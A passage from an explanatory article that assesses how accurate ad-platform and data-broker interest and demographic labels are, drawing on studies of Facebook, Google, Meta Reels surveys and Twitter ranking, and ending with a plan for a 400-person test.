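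Education doesn't fit this explanation well. Facebook described its college graduates as people who had indicated that level of education, yet a quarter of respondents didn't match. Mismatches in the group without degrees are easier to explain. Facebook had no label for people without degrees, so Sances excluded everyone listed as a graduate, which probably left in graduates who had never told Facebook about their degree.

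The two worst known failures, "Democrat" and "Black", come partly from treating interest labels as if they recorded party and race. Facebook's label for the Democratic Party covered people who had expressed an interest in the party or liked related pages. A Republican who follows news about Democrats would fit that description but count as an error in the survey. Facebook had no label for race either, and instead offered "African American multicultural affinity" for people whose activity matched that description. The figures of 59% and 23% therefore show that these interests are poor substitutes for party and race, but not that the interests themselves were wrong.

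Even as a substitute for race, 23% is surprisingly low. This ad ran in Memphis, where most people are Black, so showing it to residents at random should have produced a higher figure, unless white users were much more likely to answer.

Careless answers probably explain little of the variation. Only 20 of 51 people passed the attention check in the one survey that had one. But careless answers would also have made the age results inaccurate, and 91% of the people recruited as 18-to-24-year-olds gave an age in that range.

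### Eight countries and 137,224 answers

*Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research?* (Grow, Perrotta and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger survey, about health behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, which ran from March to August 2020 in the United States and seven European countries. The researchers bought separate ads for each combination of gender, four age groups and region, with 24 to 56 combinations per country. They compared each person's answers with the group targeted by the ad that had brought them to the survey.

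Because the ads covered every group, the study could measure recall as well as precision. A 50-year-old who arrived through an ad for people aged 18 to 24 lowers precision for the younger group and recall for the older one.

Facebook's labels matched people's survey answers on sex 98% to 99% of the time, on age group 93% to 96%, and on region 91% to 98%, depending on the country. All three matched for 86% to 93% of people. Facebook takes gender and age from what users enter, so the sex and age results mostly show that people gave Facebook and the survey the same answers. Facebook estimates region partly from phones and internet addresses.

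Some labels were less accurate than the averages suggest. In the United Kingdom, 99% of respondents aged 18 to 24 had the right age label, but only 75% of respondents with that label were in the age group. Some older users may have entered a false date of birth when they joined. The size of the group also matters, because a few wrongly labelled people make up a larger share of those with the label when the group is small. Young people made up 7% of British respondents and 17% of German ones, and in Germany 93% of those with the label were in the age group.

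London and Brussels had the same pattern, with recall of at least 98% but precision of only about 66% in London and 65% in Brussels. Most of the people wrongly placed in these cities lived in the surrounding areas, and many probably commuted. The researchers' method may have added errors in London, because they defined the city for Facebook as a circle with a 17-mile radius but asked people whether they lived within its actual, non-circular boundary.

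Grow and colleagues warn that their results may be too favourable, because people who care a lot about privacy may be less willing to answer surveys and more likely to give Facebook false details. Good results for age and sex don't guarantee good results for other traits or countries. The researchers cite earlier work in Kenya in which the education label matched only about 13% of respondents.

### When the people you want answer more often

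A survey invitation is an ad, and some people are more likely to respond to it than others. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 people with the label "cycling", of whom 200 (20%) cycle. If 10% of the cyclists respond but only 5% of the others do, the survey gets answers from 20 cyclists and 40 other people, and the label appears to be right 33% of the time instead of 20%.

In general, if s is the true share of people with the trait and they are r times as likely to answer as everyone else:

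share in the survey = rs ÷ (rs + 1 − s)

The wording of the invitation can easily cause this. In Sances's political survey, the ad first asked people whether they supported the Democratic Party, then invited those who did to take part. This should have attracted Democrats and discouraged Republicans, yet only 59% of the people recruited with the party label were Democrats. If the wording made Democrats twice as likely to answer, only about 42% of the audience were Democrats. The 97% for "very liberal" is doubtful for the same reason, and it represents 33 of 34 people.

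A neutral invitation, such as one to a survey about leisure, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because platforms also choose who sees an ad. Grow and colleagues ran campaigns that Facebook optimised for clicks, and in most age groups their respondents came disproportionately from the older end. Older people may have been more interested in a health survey, and Facebook may then have shown the ad to more of them.

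The best remedy is to send the same invitation to an untargeted audience as well. Suppose 10% of that audience cycles, and cyclists are again twice as likely to answer. Cyclists will then make up 18% of the untargeted survey's respondents, compared with 33% in the targeted one. Both figures are too high, but the ratio between them is 1.8, close to the true ratio of 2. The comparison works only if the bias is similar in both audiences, which a tester can't assume.

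Anyone repeating these studies now also has to account for Meta's automatic audience expansion. If it is on, the survey tests the audience Meta found, which may include many people without the label.

### Labels from data brokers

In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested labels that advertisers buy from data brokers. Their three studies examined more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers.

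The first study, in early 2016, tested a whole campaign. The researchers asked six ad-buying platforms, which choose websites and data sources for advertisers, to show a charity's ads to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The measurement company Nielsen checked who saw the ads, using its own panel and data from Facebook. On average, 59% of the ads reached the target group, but the share ranged from 40% to 72% across platforms.

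The other two studies tested the brokers' labels directly. For four weeks, the researchers matched brokers' cookies, small files that identify a browser, with those of people on a survey panel in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They then calculated, for example, how many of the cookies a broker had labelled "male" belonged to panel members who had said they were men. Because the panel members had already answered, the results didn't depend on who clicked on an invitation, though panel members are still volunteers.

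| Label | Average accuracy | Estimated share of population | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 25 to 54 (whole campaign) | 59% | 26.5% | 2.2 |
| Male, 25 to 54 (brokers' labels) | 24% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Male | 42% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 87% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82% | 48% | 1.7 |
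| Interested in travel | 73% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fashion | 32% | 23% | 1.4 |

The brokers did worse than a coin toss at identifying men. Shared computers explain part of this, since accuracy was 37% in households with children and 51% in those without. The panel's makeup may explain some of the rest, because if 58% of its members were women, randomly assigned "male" labels would be right 42% of the time. Neumann and colleagues compared the brokers' accuracy with the share of men in the general population, but the share of men on the panel would have been a better baseline.

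The interest labels look much more accurate, though mainly because the definition of interest was broad. People counted as interested in sports if they played any sport, followed one, went to events or wanted to read about it. They counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, even for work. For fashion, they had to say they wanted to see fashion content, and accuracy fell to 32%, though that figure comes from only two brokers.

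The lift for interests is also uncertain, because the population figures measure different things from the survey. The travel figure is the share of Australians with a passport, and the fitness figure is the share who exercise enough to benefit their health. The researchers deliberately chose low estimates, which makes the brokers look better. If 73% of the panel would have counted as interested in travel anyway, the travel labels contained no information.

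In later research, Neumann and Tucker's *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* found that brokers' profiles were more likely to be accurate for richer people, better-educated people and homeowners. Sapiezynski (2024) summarises evidence from five field tests and 15 brokers, in which better-off people were also more likely to have a profile at all. The effects of race, gender and type of job varied by country.

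One reason may be that poorer people leave fewer official records. They are less likely to own property or be registered to vote, as Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) note in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*. But even among registered voters in North Carolina, Kaplan and colleagues found that one broker had the correct age for 64% of white people and only 51% of Hispanic people. The rest were missing from its records or listed with the wrong age. An average accuracy figure can therefore be much too high for some groups, and a test that covers only people with profiles leaves out everyone the broker has missed.

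Paying for a profile doesn't guarantee that it's accurate. The Record reports that Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive, asked companies for her data and found that a large broker had listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married and has no children or Asian ancestry.

### How an imperfect label can pay for itself

An advertiser doesn't need a label to be right most of the time. Suppose untargeted ads cost $5 per thousand views and 10% of the people who see them are cyclists. Ads aimed at the label "cycling" cost $7 per thousand and reach 20% cyclists. The cost of a thousand views by cyclists is:

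- untargeted: $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50
- targeted: $7 ÷ 0.20 = $35

The label is wrong about four people out of five, but using it still saves the advertiser 30%. Targeting is worthwhile whenever the lift (here 2) exceeds the price ratio (here 1.4), so this advertiser could pay up to $10 per thousand. If the advertiser had trusted the biased survey's estimate of 33% cyclists, it would have been willing to pay almost $17 and could have lost money.

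Neumann and colleagues made a similar comparison using average prices from industry sources. Targeting raised the cost of a thousand simple display ads from $1.67 to $4.20, which includes $1.33 for the brokers' data and further fees for the software and the people who run it. The cost of a thousand video ads rose from $11.98 to $18.90, a proportionally smaller increase because video space is more expensive while the data price stays the same.

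They compared these costs with the 2.2 lift from their first study. Dividing the prices by the share of viewers in the target group gives the cost of a thousand views by men aged 25 to 54:

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Display ads | $6.30 | $7.12 |
| Video ads | $45.21 | $32.03 |

So targeting paid for itself with video ads but not with display ads. The video result may not apply to interest labels, because their lift was lower. At the same prices, a thousand video views by people interested in sports would cost about $18 without targeting and $22 with it. For fitness, targeting would cut the cost from about $25 to $23. The sports label would lose money even though it was right 87% of the time, far more often than the hypothetical cycling label, which would save money despite being right only 20% of the time.

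These prices are averages from several years ago, and advertisers that run their own campaigns can avoid some of the fees. The calculation also treats every view by a sports fan as equally valuable, whether or not the ad changes what they buy.

### Google's age and gender labels

Advertising platforms don't publish estimates of how accurate their demographic data is (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026, *Into the Unknown*), so the evidence comes from outside studies. Three checked the age and gender that Google showed on its ad dashboard.

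In the earliest study, *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues asked about 500 people on Mechanical Turk to copy their Ad Settings page into a survey. (The paper dates the survey to October 2014 in one place and 2016 in another.) The page had two sets of labels, one for Google's own services and one for ads elsewhere on the web. Among the 397 people who were logged in, Google was right about gender for 66% or 74%, depending on the set, and about age for 67% or 65%.

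Reitinger and colleagues found much higher figures in late 2022. Google was right about gender for 145 of 152 people (95%) and about age for 129 of 145 (89%). They describe this as a large improvement on the earlier study, but the two studies calculated accuracy differently. Tschantz and colleagues counted people without a label as people Google hadn't got right, while the later study left them out. If we leave them out of both, the improvement is much smaller:

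| Study | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Tschantz and colleagues, all logged-in users | 66% to 74% | 65% to 67% |
| Tschantz and colleagues, users with a label | 90% to 93% | 80% to 88% |
| Reitinger and colleagues, users with a label | 95% | 89% |
| Caravaca and colleagues, users with a label | 94% | 84% |

The share of people with labels changed more. In the earlier study, between 18% and 29% of logged-in users had no gender label, compared with about 3% in 2022. Part of that drop comes from a difference in sampling, because the 2022 study excluded people with no dashboard data.

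Missing labels affect advertisers as well as researchers. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that wanted its ads for small-business support to reach men and women equally. On Google, targeting men and women separately leaves out everyone whose gender is "unknown". These users are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which is more common among poorer people. Non-binary people who do have a label may have the wrong one, as all four in Reitinger and colleagues' results did.

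Google was less accurate on other personal details. Caravaca and colleagues asked participants to mark each of Google's demographic labels as correct or incorrect. Participants marked as correct 73% of the labels about parenthood, 66% about home ownership, 62% about relationships and 59% about the industry they worked in. The home ownership figure is particularly unimpressive because there are only two options, owner and renter. If Google labelled people homeowners by default, as it did with unused accounts in *Echoes of Privacy*, the 66% could largely reflect how many participants owned their homes.

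### Why success with gender doesn't carry over to interests

In the same study by Caravaca and colleagues, 94% of Google's gender labels were correct, but participants gave four or five stars to only 40% of the interests Google inferred. The two questions were different, so the 54-point gap doesn't measure how much harder interests are to infer, though there are good reasons to expect a gap.

Google often doesn't have to infer gender, because many people enter it when they create an account. The results for logged-out users in Tschantz and colleagues' study suggest how much this helps. Google gave only 22 of those 84 people a gender label, and about 18 of these labels were right. It gave 18 of the 84 an age label, and only about half of these were right. These numbers are small, but the data brokers, who also had to work from browsing, did badly on both traits too.

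Gender is also easier to guess than interests. A platform that labels everyone male or female at random will be right about half the time, while one that assigns random interests from a list of thousands will mostly be wrong unless it sticks to popular ones. An old gender label is usually still correct because most people's gender stays the same for life, but someone who was interested in prams two years ago may have no interest in them now.

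It would be just as risky to assume that inaccurate demographic labels mean inaccurate interest labels. Caravaca and colleagues suggest that if Google struggles with simple facts such as home ownership, it will probably struggle with interests too. But in Neumann and colleagues' tests, brokers that couldn't tell men from women were right about interest in sports 87% of the time, because so many people have some interest in sports.

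Demographic questions are still worth adding to a survey about interests, because they can reveal faults in the test. If Facebook's age labels matched 93% to 96% of people in a large study but match only 60% in a new one, the tester may have mixed up the survey links, recruited people who share accounts or paid people who didn't read the questions. Any of these would also make the interest labels look less accurate than they are, so the tester should find the cause before blaming the platform for the mismatches.

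## Testing the ads and recommendations people receive

To find out whether people get suitable ads, researchers have to look at the ads as well as the profile, because someone whose profile is mostly wrong can still get mostly suitable ads. Suppose a platform has given someone 300 interests, of which 100 are right. If advertisers use only 20 of the 300, each equally often, and 15 of those 20 are right, three-quarters of the ads aimed at this person's interests will be about things they like. Someone whose profile is mostly right can also get mostly unsuitable ads, if an advertiser with a large budget keeps using one of the wrong interests.

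### Most labels may never lead to an ad

Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook*, compared people's labels with the ads they received. People had installed a browser plug-in to see how much money Facebook was making from them, and it recorded more than seven million ads between October 2016 and May 2018. The median user had 320 labels, so for this comparison the researchers kept only the 1,939 people who had received at least 320 ads.

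They followed the links in the ads to the advertisers' websites and looked up each site in a directory run by the security company McAfee, which sorts websites into 109 categories. Software then scored how close each category was in meaning to each of the person's labels. The researchers counted a label as related to an ad if the score reached a threshold, and tried three thresholds:

| Threshold | Example of a pair with this score | Median share of labels related to an ad | Number out of 320 |
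|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adware and malware | 0.71% | 2 |
| 0.7 | Art and sculpture | 5.38% | 17 |
| 0.5 | Art and interior design | 22.76% | 73 |

Even with the loosest threshold, about 247 of the median user's labels had nothing to do with any ad they received.

These figures may be too low because the categories were crude. McAfee classed the websites behind 44% of the ads as online shopping, so an ad for running shoes might not have matched the label "running". The plug-in also missed ads on phones. Even a match doesn't show that the advertiser used the label, since a gallery, for example, may have advertised to everybody in its city. But the figures are so low that the main result probably holds. Ten advertisers accounted for half of the median user's ads, so hundreds of labels are unlikely to have mattered much.

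Many ads don't depend on an interest label. Caravaca and colleagues collected ads from more than 8,000 advertisers on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. Only 1,477 of those ads listed an interest as a reason they were shown, which is less than a fifth even if there was only one ad per advertiser. The other advertisers may have chosen people by age or location, or uploaded a list of customers.

### Do platforms know which labels are good?

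The 1,477 ads went to 128 of the 154 participants. Because participants had also rated their labels, Caravaca and colleagues could compare the labels behind these ads with all the labels that people had rated:

| | Facebook | LinkedIn | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads aimed at an interest | 572 | 316 | 589 |
| All labels: 4 or 5 stars | 38.6% | 42.0% | 36.7% or 45.7% |
| Labels used in ads: 4 or 5 stars | 61.5% | 49.7% | 62.1% |
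| All labels: 1 or 2 stars | 44.4% | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| Labels used in ads: 1 or 2 stars | 22.9% | 22.5% | 18.7% |

The paper gives two starting figures for Twitter, 36.7% in its main table and 45.7% in the comparison with ads. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because people gave one or two stars to 48.4% of Twitter's labels and three stars to 14.9%, which leaves 36.7%. The rise on Twitter was therefore probably 25 percentage points, or 16 if the higher figure is correct.

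These are ratings of the labels, not of the ads. Someone who gave "cycling" five stars may still have found the cycling ad useless.

Caravaca and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms can tell good labels from bad ones, and add that they could delete the bad ones with little loss. Sabir, Lafontaine and Das had noticed the same pattern on Facebook, though in only 102 ads shown to 37 people.

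But advertisers' preference for popular subjects could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 20% of a person's labels are popular subjects and 80% are niche ones, and people rate 70% of the popular labels and 30% of the niche labels as relevant. Across the whole profile, (0.2 × 70%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 38% of the labels are relevant. If advertisers aim 80% of their ads at the popular subjects, the share of ads aimed at a relevant label is (0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 62%. These invented numbers reproduce Facebook's rise almost exactly, although the platform in the example has no information about which labels are right.

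Several details of the study fit this explanation:

- The rise was smallest on LinkedIn, where the labels used in ads had only slightly larger audiences than the rest (a median of 130 million people compared with 95 million). On Twitter, the median audience was twice as large for labels used in ads, and on Facebook the difference was larger still.
- Technology and computing accounted for 858 of the 2,231 labels that the researchers list by category, or 38%. Most participants were men and three-quarters were 35 or younger, so they may have liked technology more than most people do.
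- Twitter's explanations for its ads never mention keywords, only its 374 general interests. The ratings of whole profiles seem to include the keywords, which are often obscure. Some of Twitter's rise may come from leaving them out.

The order of the task may also have raised the ratings for labels taken from ads. Participants scrolled through their feeds to collect ads, then rated the labels from those ads before any others. Someone who had just seen a laptop ad may have been more likely to call laptops relevant.

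The platforms probably still contribute something, since they rank ads partly by how likely each person is to respond, but the study can't separate their contribution from the advertisers'. A platform also may not have a hidden list of good labels that it could publish, because its model may predict that someone will click on a particular ad for bicycle lights without scoring the label "cycling".

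A fairer test would keep the label the same. Among participants with the label "cycling", researchers could compare the ratings of those who received an ad aimed at cyclists with the ratings of those who didn't. Popularity couldn't explain a difference, because everyone would be rating the same subject. If the people who received the ad liked cycling more, the platform had probably picked out the real cyclists. Few participants will share any one label, so researchers would need to combine the results for many labels. They should also compare people who saw similar numbers of ads, and present the labels in random order.

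### Asking about the ads themselves

Clicks are so rare that they are a poor way to find out whether people welcome their ads. Arrate and colleagues estimated that an advertiser who showed someone 20 ads had about a 2% chance of getting at least one click.

Bashir and colleagues instead asked people about the ads they remembered. Participants remembered more ads, and found them more useful, when they liked the subject. For subjects they didn't care about, they remembered more ads when the subject was on Facebook's list of their interests than when it was on Google's or eXelate's. The researchers suggest that Facebook's very long lists make it harder for advertisers to find the interests that matter.

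Memory alone could explain why subjects that strongly interested people made up 49% of the ads they remembered but only 27% of their labels. If companies had spread their ads evenly over all the labels, people would have needed to remember ads on those subjects about 2.6 times as often as other ads, which is a large difference but not an absurd one.

The survey also asked about any ad on the subject, regardless of who placed it or why. Someone with the label "cricket" may have remembered an ad that a cricket website showed to every visitor. The results are therefore weak evidence that people saw those ads because of their labels.

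Asking about each ad soon after it appears would be better. Caravaca and colleagues came close by having every participant rate the relevance of at least 50 recent ads from one to five stars, but they left the results for future research. Those ratings could show whether ads aimed at a five-star interest were more welcome than ads that reached people in other ways.

Companies usually judge their ads by what people do. Meta (2026) reports that its Adaptive Ranking Model, a much larger model for choosing ads, increased conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among targeted users after it launched on Instagram in late 2025. Meta changed the ranking model, not the labels on people's dashboards, so ads can improve by this measure while the visible profile gets no better. The figures don't show whether people found the ads more useful.

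### How Meta surveys people in the feed

For recommended videos, Meta does ask. Meta's January 2026 account of the User True Interest Survey on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, describes the following process:

1. **Choose sessions at random.** Every day, Meta picks a certain proportion of people's viewing sessions.
2. **Ask one question.** The person sees "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The question refers to a video they have just seen, so they don't have to remember much.
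3. **Weight the answers.** Some kinds of people are more likely to be asked or to reply, and Meta adjusts for this.
4. **Reduce them to two groups.** Meta turns the five possible answers into "match" and "no match", which makes them less noisy and easier to model.
5. **Train a small model on them.** Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes about the same person and video, along with information about the person's behaviour and the video's content. The small model can then estimate how well a video matches someone's interests without asking them.
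6. **Adjust the feed.** Videos with a high predicted match move up a little, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predictions to reorder people's interest profiles and find more videos for them.

For *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and six colleagues, all at Meta, collected 58,872 answers to the same question in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Their survey could appear after any video, including one the person had skipped. This is essential because a survey shown only after people finished a video would miss most of the bad recommendations. The researchers also varied the order of the possible answers and let people ignore the question.

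The researchers estimated each person's chance of responding from their age, region, activity and time on the platform, then gave more weight to the answers of people who were unlikely to respond. Suppose a platform surveys 500 heavy users and 500 light users. Of the heavy users, 100 reply and 80 of them report a match. Of the light users, 25 reply and 10 of them report a match. The unweighted result is 90 ÷ 125 = 72%. But each heavy user who replied stands for five people and each light user for 20, so the weighted result is (80 × 5 + 10 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 60%.

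Weighting corrects only for differences that the platform has measured. If people of every age and activity level ignore surveys when a video has annoyed them, the satisfaction estimate will still be too high.

### What Meta's figures imply

Meta compared its new model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests, and used the survey answers as the standard:

| | Old rules | New model |
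|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Precision and recall here count videos instead of labels. Accuracy is the share of all videos, matching or not, that the system classed correctly.

Meta doesn't say how many of the videos matched people's interests, but we can work it out. Call this share p, recall r and precision q. The system makes two kinds of mistake. It misses a share p(1 − r) of all videos, which are matches that it failed to find. It finds a share pr, and since these are only a fraction q of everything it calls a match, it must also wrongly call pr(1 − q) ÷ q a match. So:

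accuracy = 1 − p[(1 − r) + r(1 − q) ÷ q]

For the old rules, the part in square brackets is 1.032, so p = 0.405 ÷ 1.032 = 39.2%. For the new model it is 0.724, so p = 0.285 ÷ 0.724 = 39.4%. Meta does not report p. Deriving it from Meta's six figures assumes that they all came from the same sample of answers, which looks reasonable because the two results are so close.

If about 39% of videos matched, a system that always answered "no match" would be right about 61% of the time. That is slightly better than the old rules' 59.5%. For 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly:

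| | Old rules | New model | Always "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 | 0 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 | 393 |
| Wrongly called matches | 191 | 151 | 0 |
| Correctly rejected | 416 | 456 | 607 |

The old rules had some value, because a system that never finds a match can't recommend anything. A video they picked was about 1.2 times as likely to match as a video chosen at random from the sample. This ratio, called lift, was 1.6 for the new model. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, rose from about 0.14 to 0.41. The new model is clearly better, and accuracy alone would not have shown how weak the old rules were.

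The comparison gives the new model one advantage, because Meta trained it to predict answers to this question, whereas the old rules relied on signs such as likes and viewing time. Some of the gain may come from learning how people use a five-point scale.

The 39% also depends on where Meta drew the line between "match" and "no match", which it doesn't state. If an answer of 3 counts as no match, many of the other 61% may have been videos that people found moderately interesting. Meta also found that people's sense of a match depends partly on a video's sound, style and mood, so someone correctly identified as a keen cook might still reject a cooking video because of its irritating music. The old rules' precision of 48.3% is therefore not the share of interest labels that were right, and it isn't comparable with the 38.6% for Facebook's ad labels.

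Meta then tested the new model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If these changes are relative, and high ratings started at around 39% of answers, their share would have risen to about 41%. That is a real improvement for a service of this size, but most videos would still not get a high rating.

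Other platforms have had results of a similar size. *USM* (2024) describes a model that learns from survey answers and corrects for bias in who responds. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

### A match doesn't mean people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether survey answers helped predict who would return to watch videos the next day. Their model was right 78.0% of the time without survey answers. Adding people's answers about whether a video matched their interests raised this to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement. Adding answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised it to 83.0%.

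This seems to conflict with Meta's January account that using predicted interest matches in the ranking improved retention, meaning that more people kept coming back, but both can be true. One person's opinion of one video may add almost nothing to a prediction of what they will do tomorrow, especially if the model already has 28 days of their activity. Choosing hundreds of videos better may still bring a few more people back.

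The effects on retention can be tiny. When the researchers ranked videos partly by people's predicted intention to return, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026) and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6% (±1.3). The benefit was clear from the drop in complaints but would have been hard to notice from visits alone.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. The results from Meta's researchers suggest more caution, because the answer depends on which kind of satisfaction the question is about. Their interest question and their return question correlated at 0.58, so the two overlap but are far from interchangeable. (The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.70 for this correlation, which doesn't contain it, so one of the figures must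 be wrong.)

### Would the same survey work for ads?

These survey results are all about recommended videos, so they don't show how well Meta's ads match people's interests. A platform can move a well-matched video up the feed, but it may not show the best-matched ad if the advertiser has bid too little or spent its budget. People also judge ads differently from videos. A cyclist may enjoy videos about bicycles but have no use for an ad for a bicycle like the one they bought last week.

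The method would carry over with two questions in place of one, asked after a random sample of ads: "Are you interested in this subject?" and "Was this ad useful to you?" The combination of answers suggests what went wrong:

| | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Interested** | Good match | Right subject, wrong product or wrong time |
| **Not interested** | A need without an interest, such as a present for someone else | Wrong label, or an ad that didn't depend on one |

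An outside researcher could ask these questions through a browser extension like Caravaca and colleagues', which saved the text and images of ads. The extension could also add decoys, which would be ads that other people in the same country had received. If people found the decoys just as useful as their own ads, the targeting would have added nothing they could notice.

### Twitter's ranking and what people say they want

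An outside study has already made this kind of comparison for ordinary posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking, which predicted what people would engage with, showed them the posts they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week.

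A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each participant, and covered the page so the participant couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, and answered questions about its politics and emotions. The researchers left out ads.

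People rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) higher than the most recent tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent ones, so the figure would be only about 45%.

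Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A tester who judged the ranking by time spent would have called it a clear success. People may have been less pleased because the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations).

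The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated preference by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the 20 or so they had rated. As expected, people liked these tweets more, since their own answers had selected them. The new timeline was also less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

The drawback was that most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

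The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked roughly half of them. A real platform has far more posts but very few ratings, so it would have to predict people's answers, as Meta does. Participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Some may have tired of answering the same questions about 20 tweets.

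The political result is the most useful one for testing interest profiles. The users may well have been interested in politics, and Twitter may have labelled them correctly, but its ranking still picked political tweets that they wanted less than the latest ones. The study can't show whether the same thing happens with ads. Advertisers want people to buy something, and an ad that angers its audience may not sell much.

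*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem depends on which actions a platform learns from. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked people about their values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm favoured. So people had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

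The posts that participants liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. The correlation between participants' own values and those in the posts they replied to was slightly negative for Democrats (−0.07) and only 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply because they disagree, as the test accounts that criticised Harry Potter on Facebook did. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. It may therefore show people more of the kind of posts they argue with, which may lead to more such replies. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say that an experiment is needed to confirm this explanation.

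## Planning a complete test and reporting its uncertainty

Surveys, label ratings and behaviour logs each miss something the others can supply, so an outside researcher learns most by using all three with the same people. The order matters because each step can influence the next.

### A plan for 400 people

Suppose a researcher wants to test one platform's interest labels on 400 of its users, using a browser extension that copies each user's ad dashboard and records the websites they visit.

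1. **Before recruiting:** write down how the results will decide the question, and publish this with a date.
2. **Day 1:** ask everyone how interested they are in the same 40 subjects, then ask which devices they use and whether anyone shares their account. This comes first because seeing a label can change someone's answer.
3. **Days 1 to 7:** copy the profile once a day, starting after the survey. The researcher needs these copies before participants see their labels, since some will delete the ones they dislike.
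4. **Day 8:** have participants rate 30 of their own labels mixed with 30 from another user, with the usual checks for careless answers.
5. **Days 15 to 42:** record four weeks of visits and, from those who agree, purchases. This comes last so that the behaviour used to test the labels can't also have created them.
6. **Day 43:** repeat ten of the original questions and ask about any surprising results.

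Researchers who ask people directly for their data can link it to separate measures, such as a survey (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026, *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*).

The repeated questions show how consistently people answer. If people change 15% of their answers, and random slips cause all the changes, even a perfect profile would disagree with about 8% of the first answers.

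Rating labels could also affect what people do next, since someone reminded of cruises may look at some. The researcher can check this by having 100 randomly chosen participants rate their labels on day 43 instead. If their behaviour fits their profiles about as well as everyone else's, the rating task probably had little effect.

### Deciding in advance what would count as success

For the main result, the researcher could count a label as accepted if the participant gives it four or five stars. For each participant, the researcher would subtract the percentage of the other user's labels they accept from the percentage of their own, then average these differences across participants. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 10 percentage points, the researcher would conclude that the profiles contain useful information about individuals. If it is all below 10, the conclusion would be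 that they don't contain enough to be useful. Otherwise, the test would be inconclusive.

If people accept 48% of their own labels and 31% of the others, the difference is 17 points. If that difference has a standard deviation of 25 points across 400 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × 25 ÷ √400, or about 2.5 points. The interval runs from 14.5 to 19.5, so the profiles pass. A difference of 11 points would be inconclusive, because its interval would run from 8.5 to 13.5.

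The 10-point threshold is a judgement, and an advertiser might want a different one. Like the cut-off for a relevant rating, it has to be set before anyone sees the results.

The rule should name one main result. If the researcher tested all 40 subjects separately at the usual 5% level, about two would appear significant even if the platform had assigned every label at random.

The plan should also say whom the researcher will exclude. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park set the minimum amounts of data for the stricter comparisons before looking at the results. This mattered because the third of users whose clicks matched their declared interests worst had a median of two clicks, compared with eight for the third whose clicks matched best. Requiring at least five clicks raised the average overlap, but only 302 of the 698 users had that many. A researcher should therefore publish the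 result with and without users who have little data.

### Why 45,310 ratings count as about 1,500

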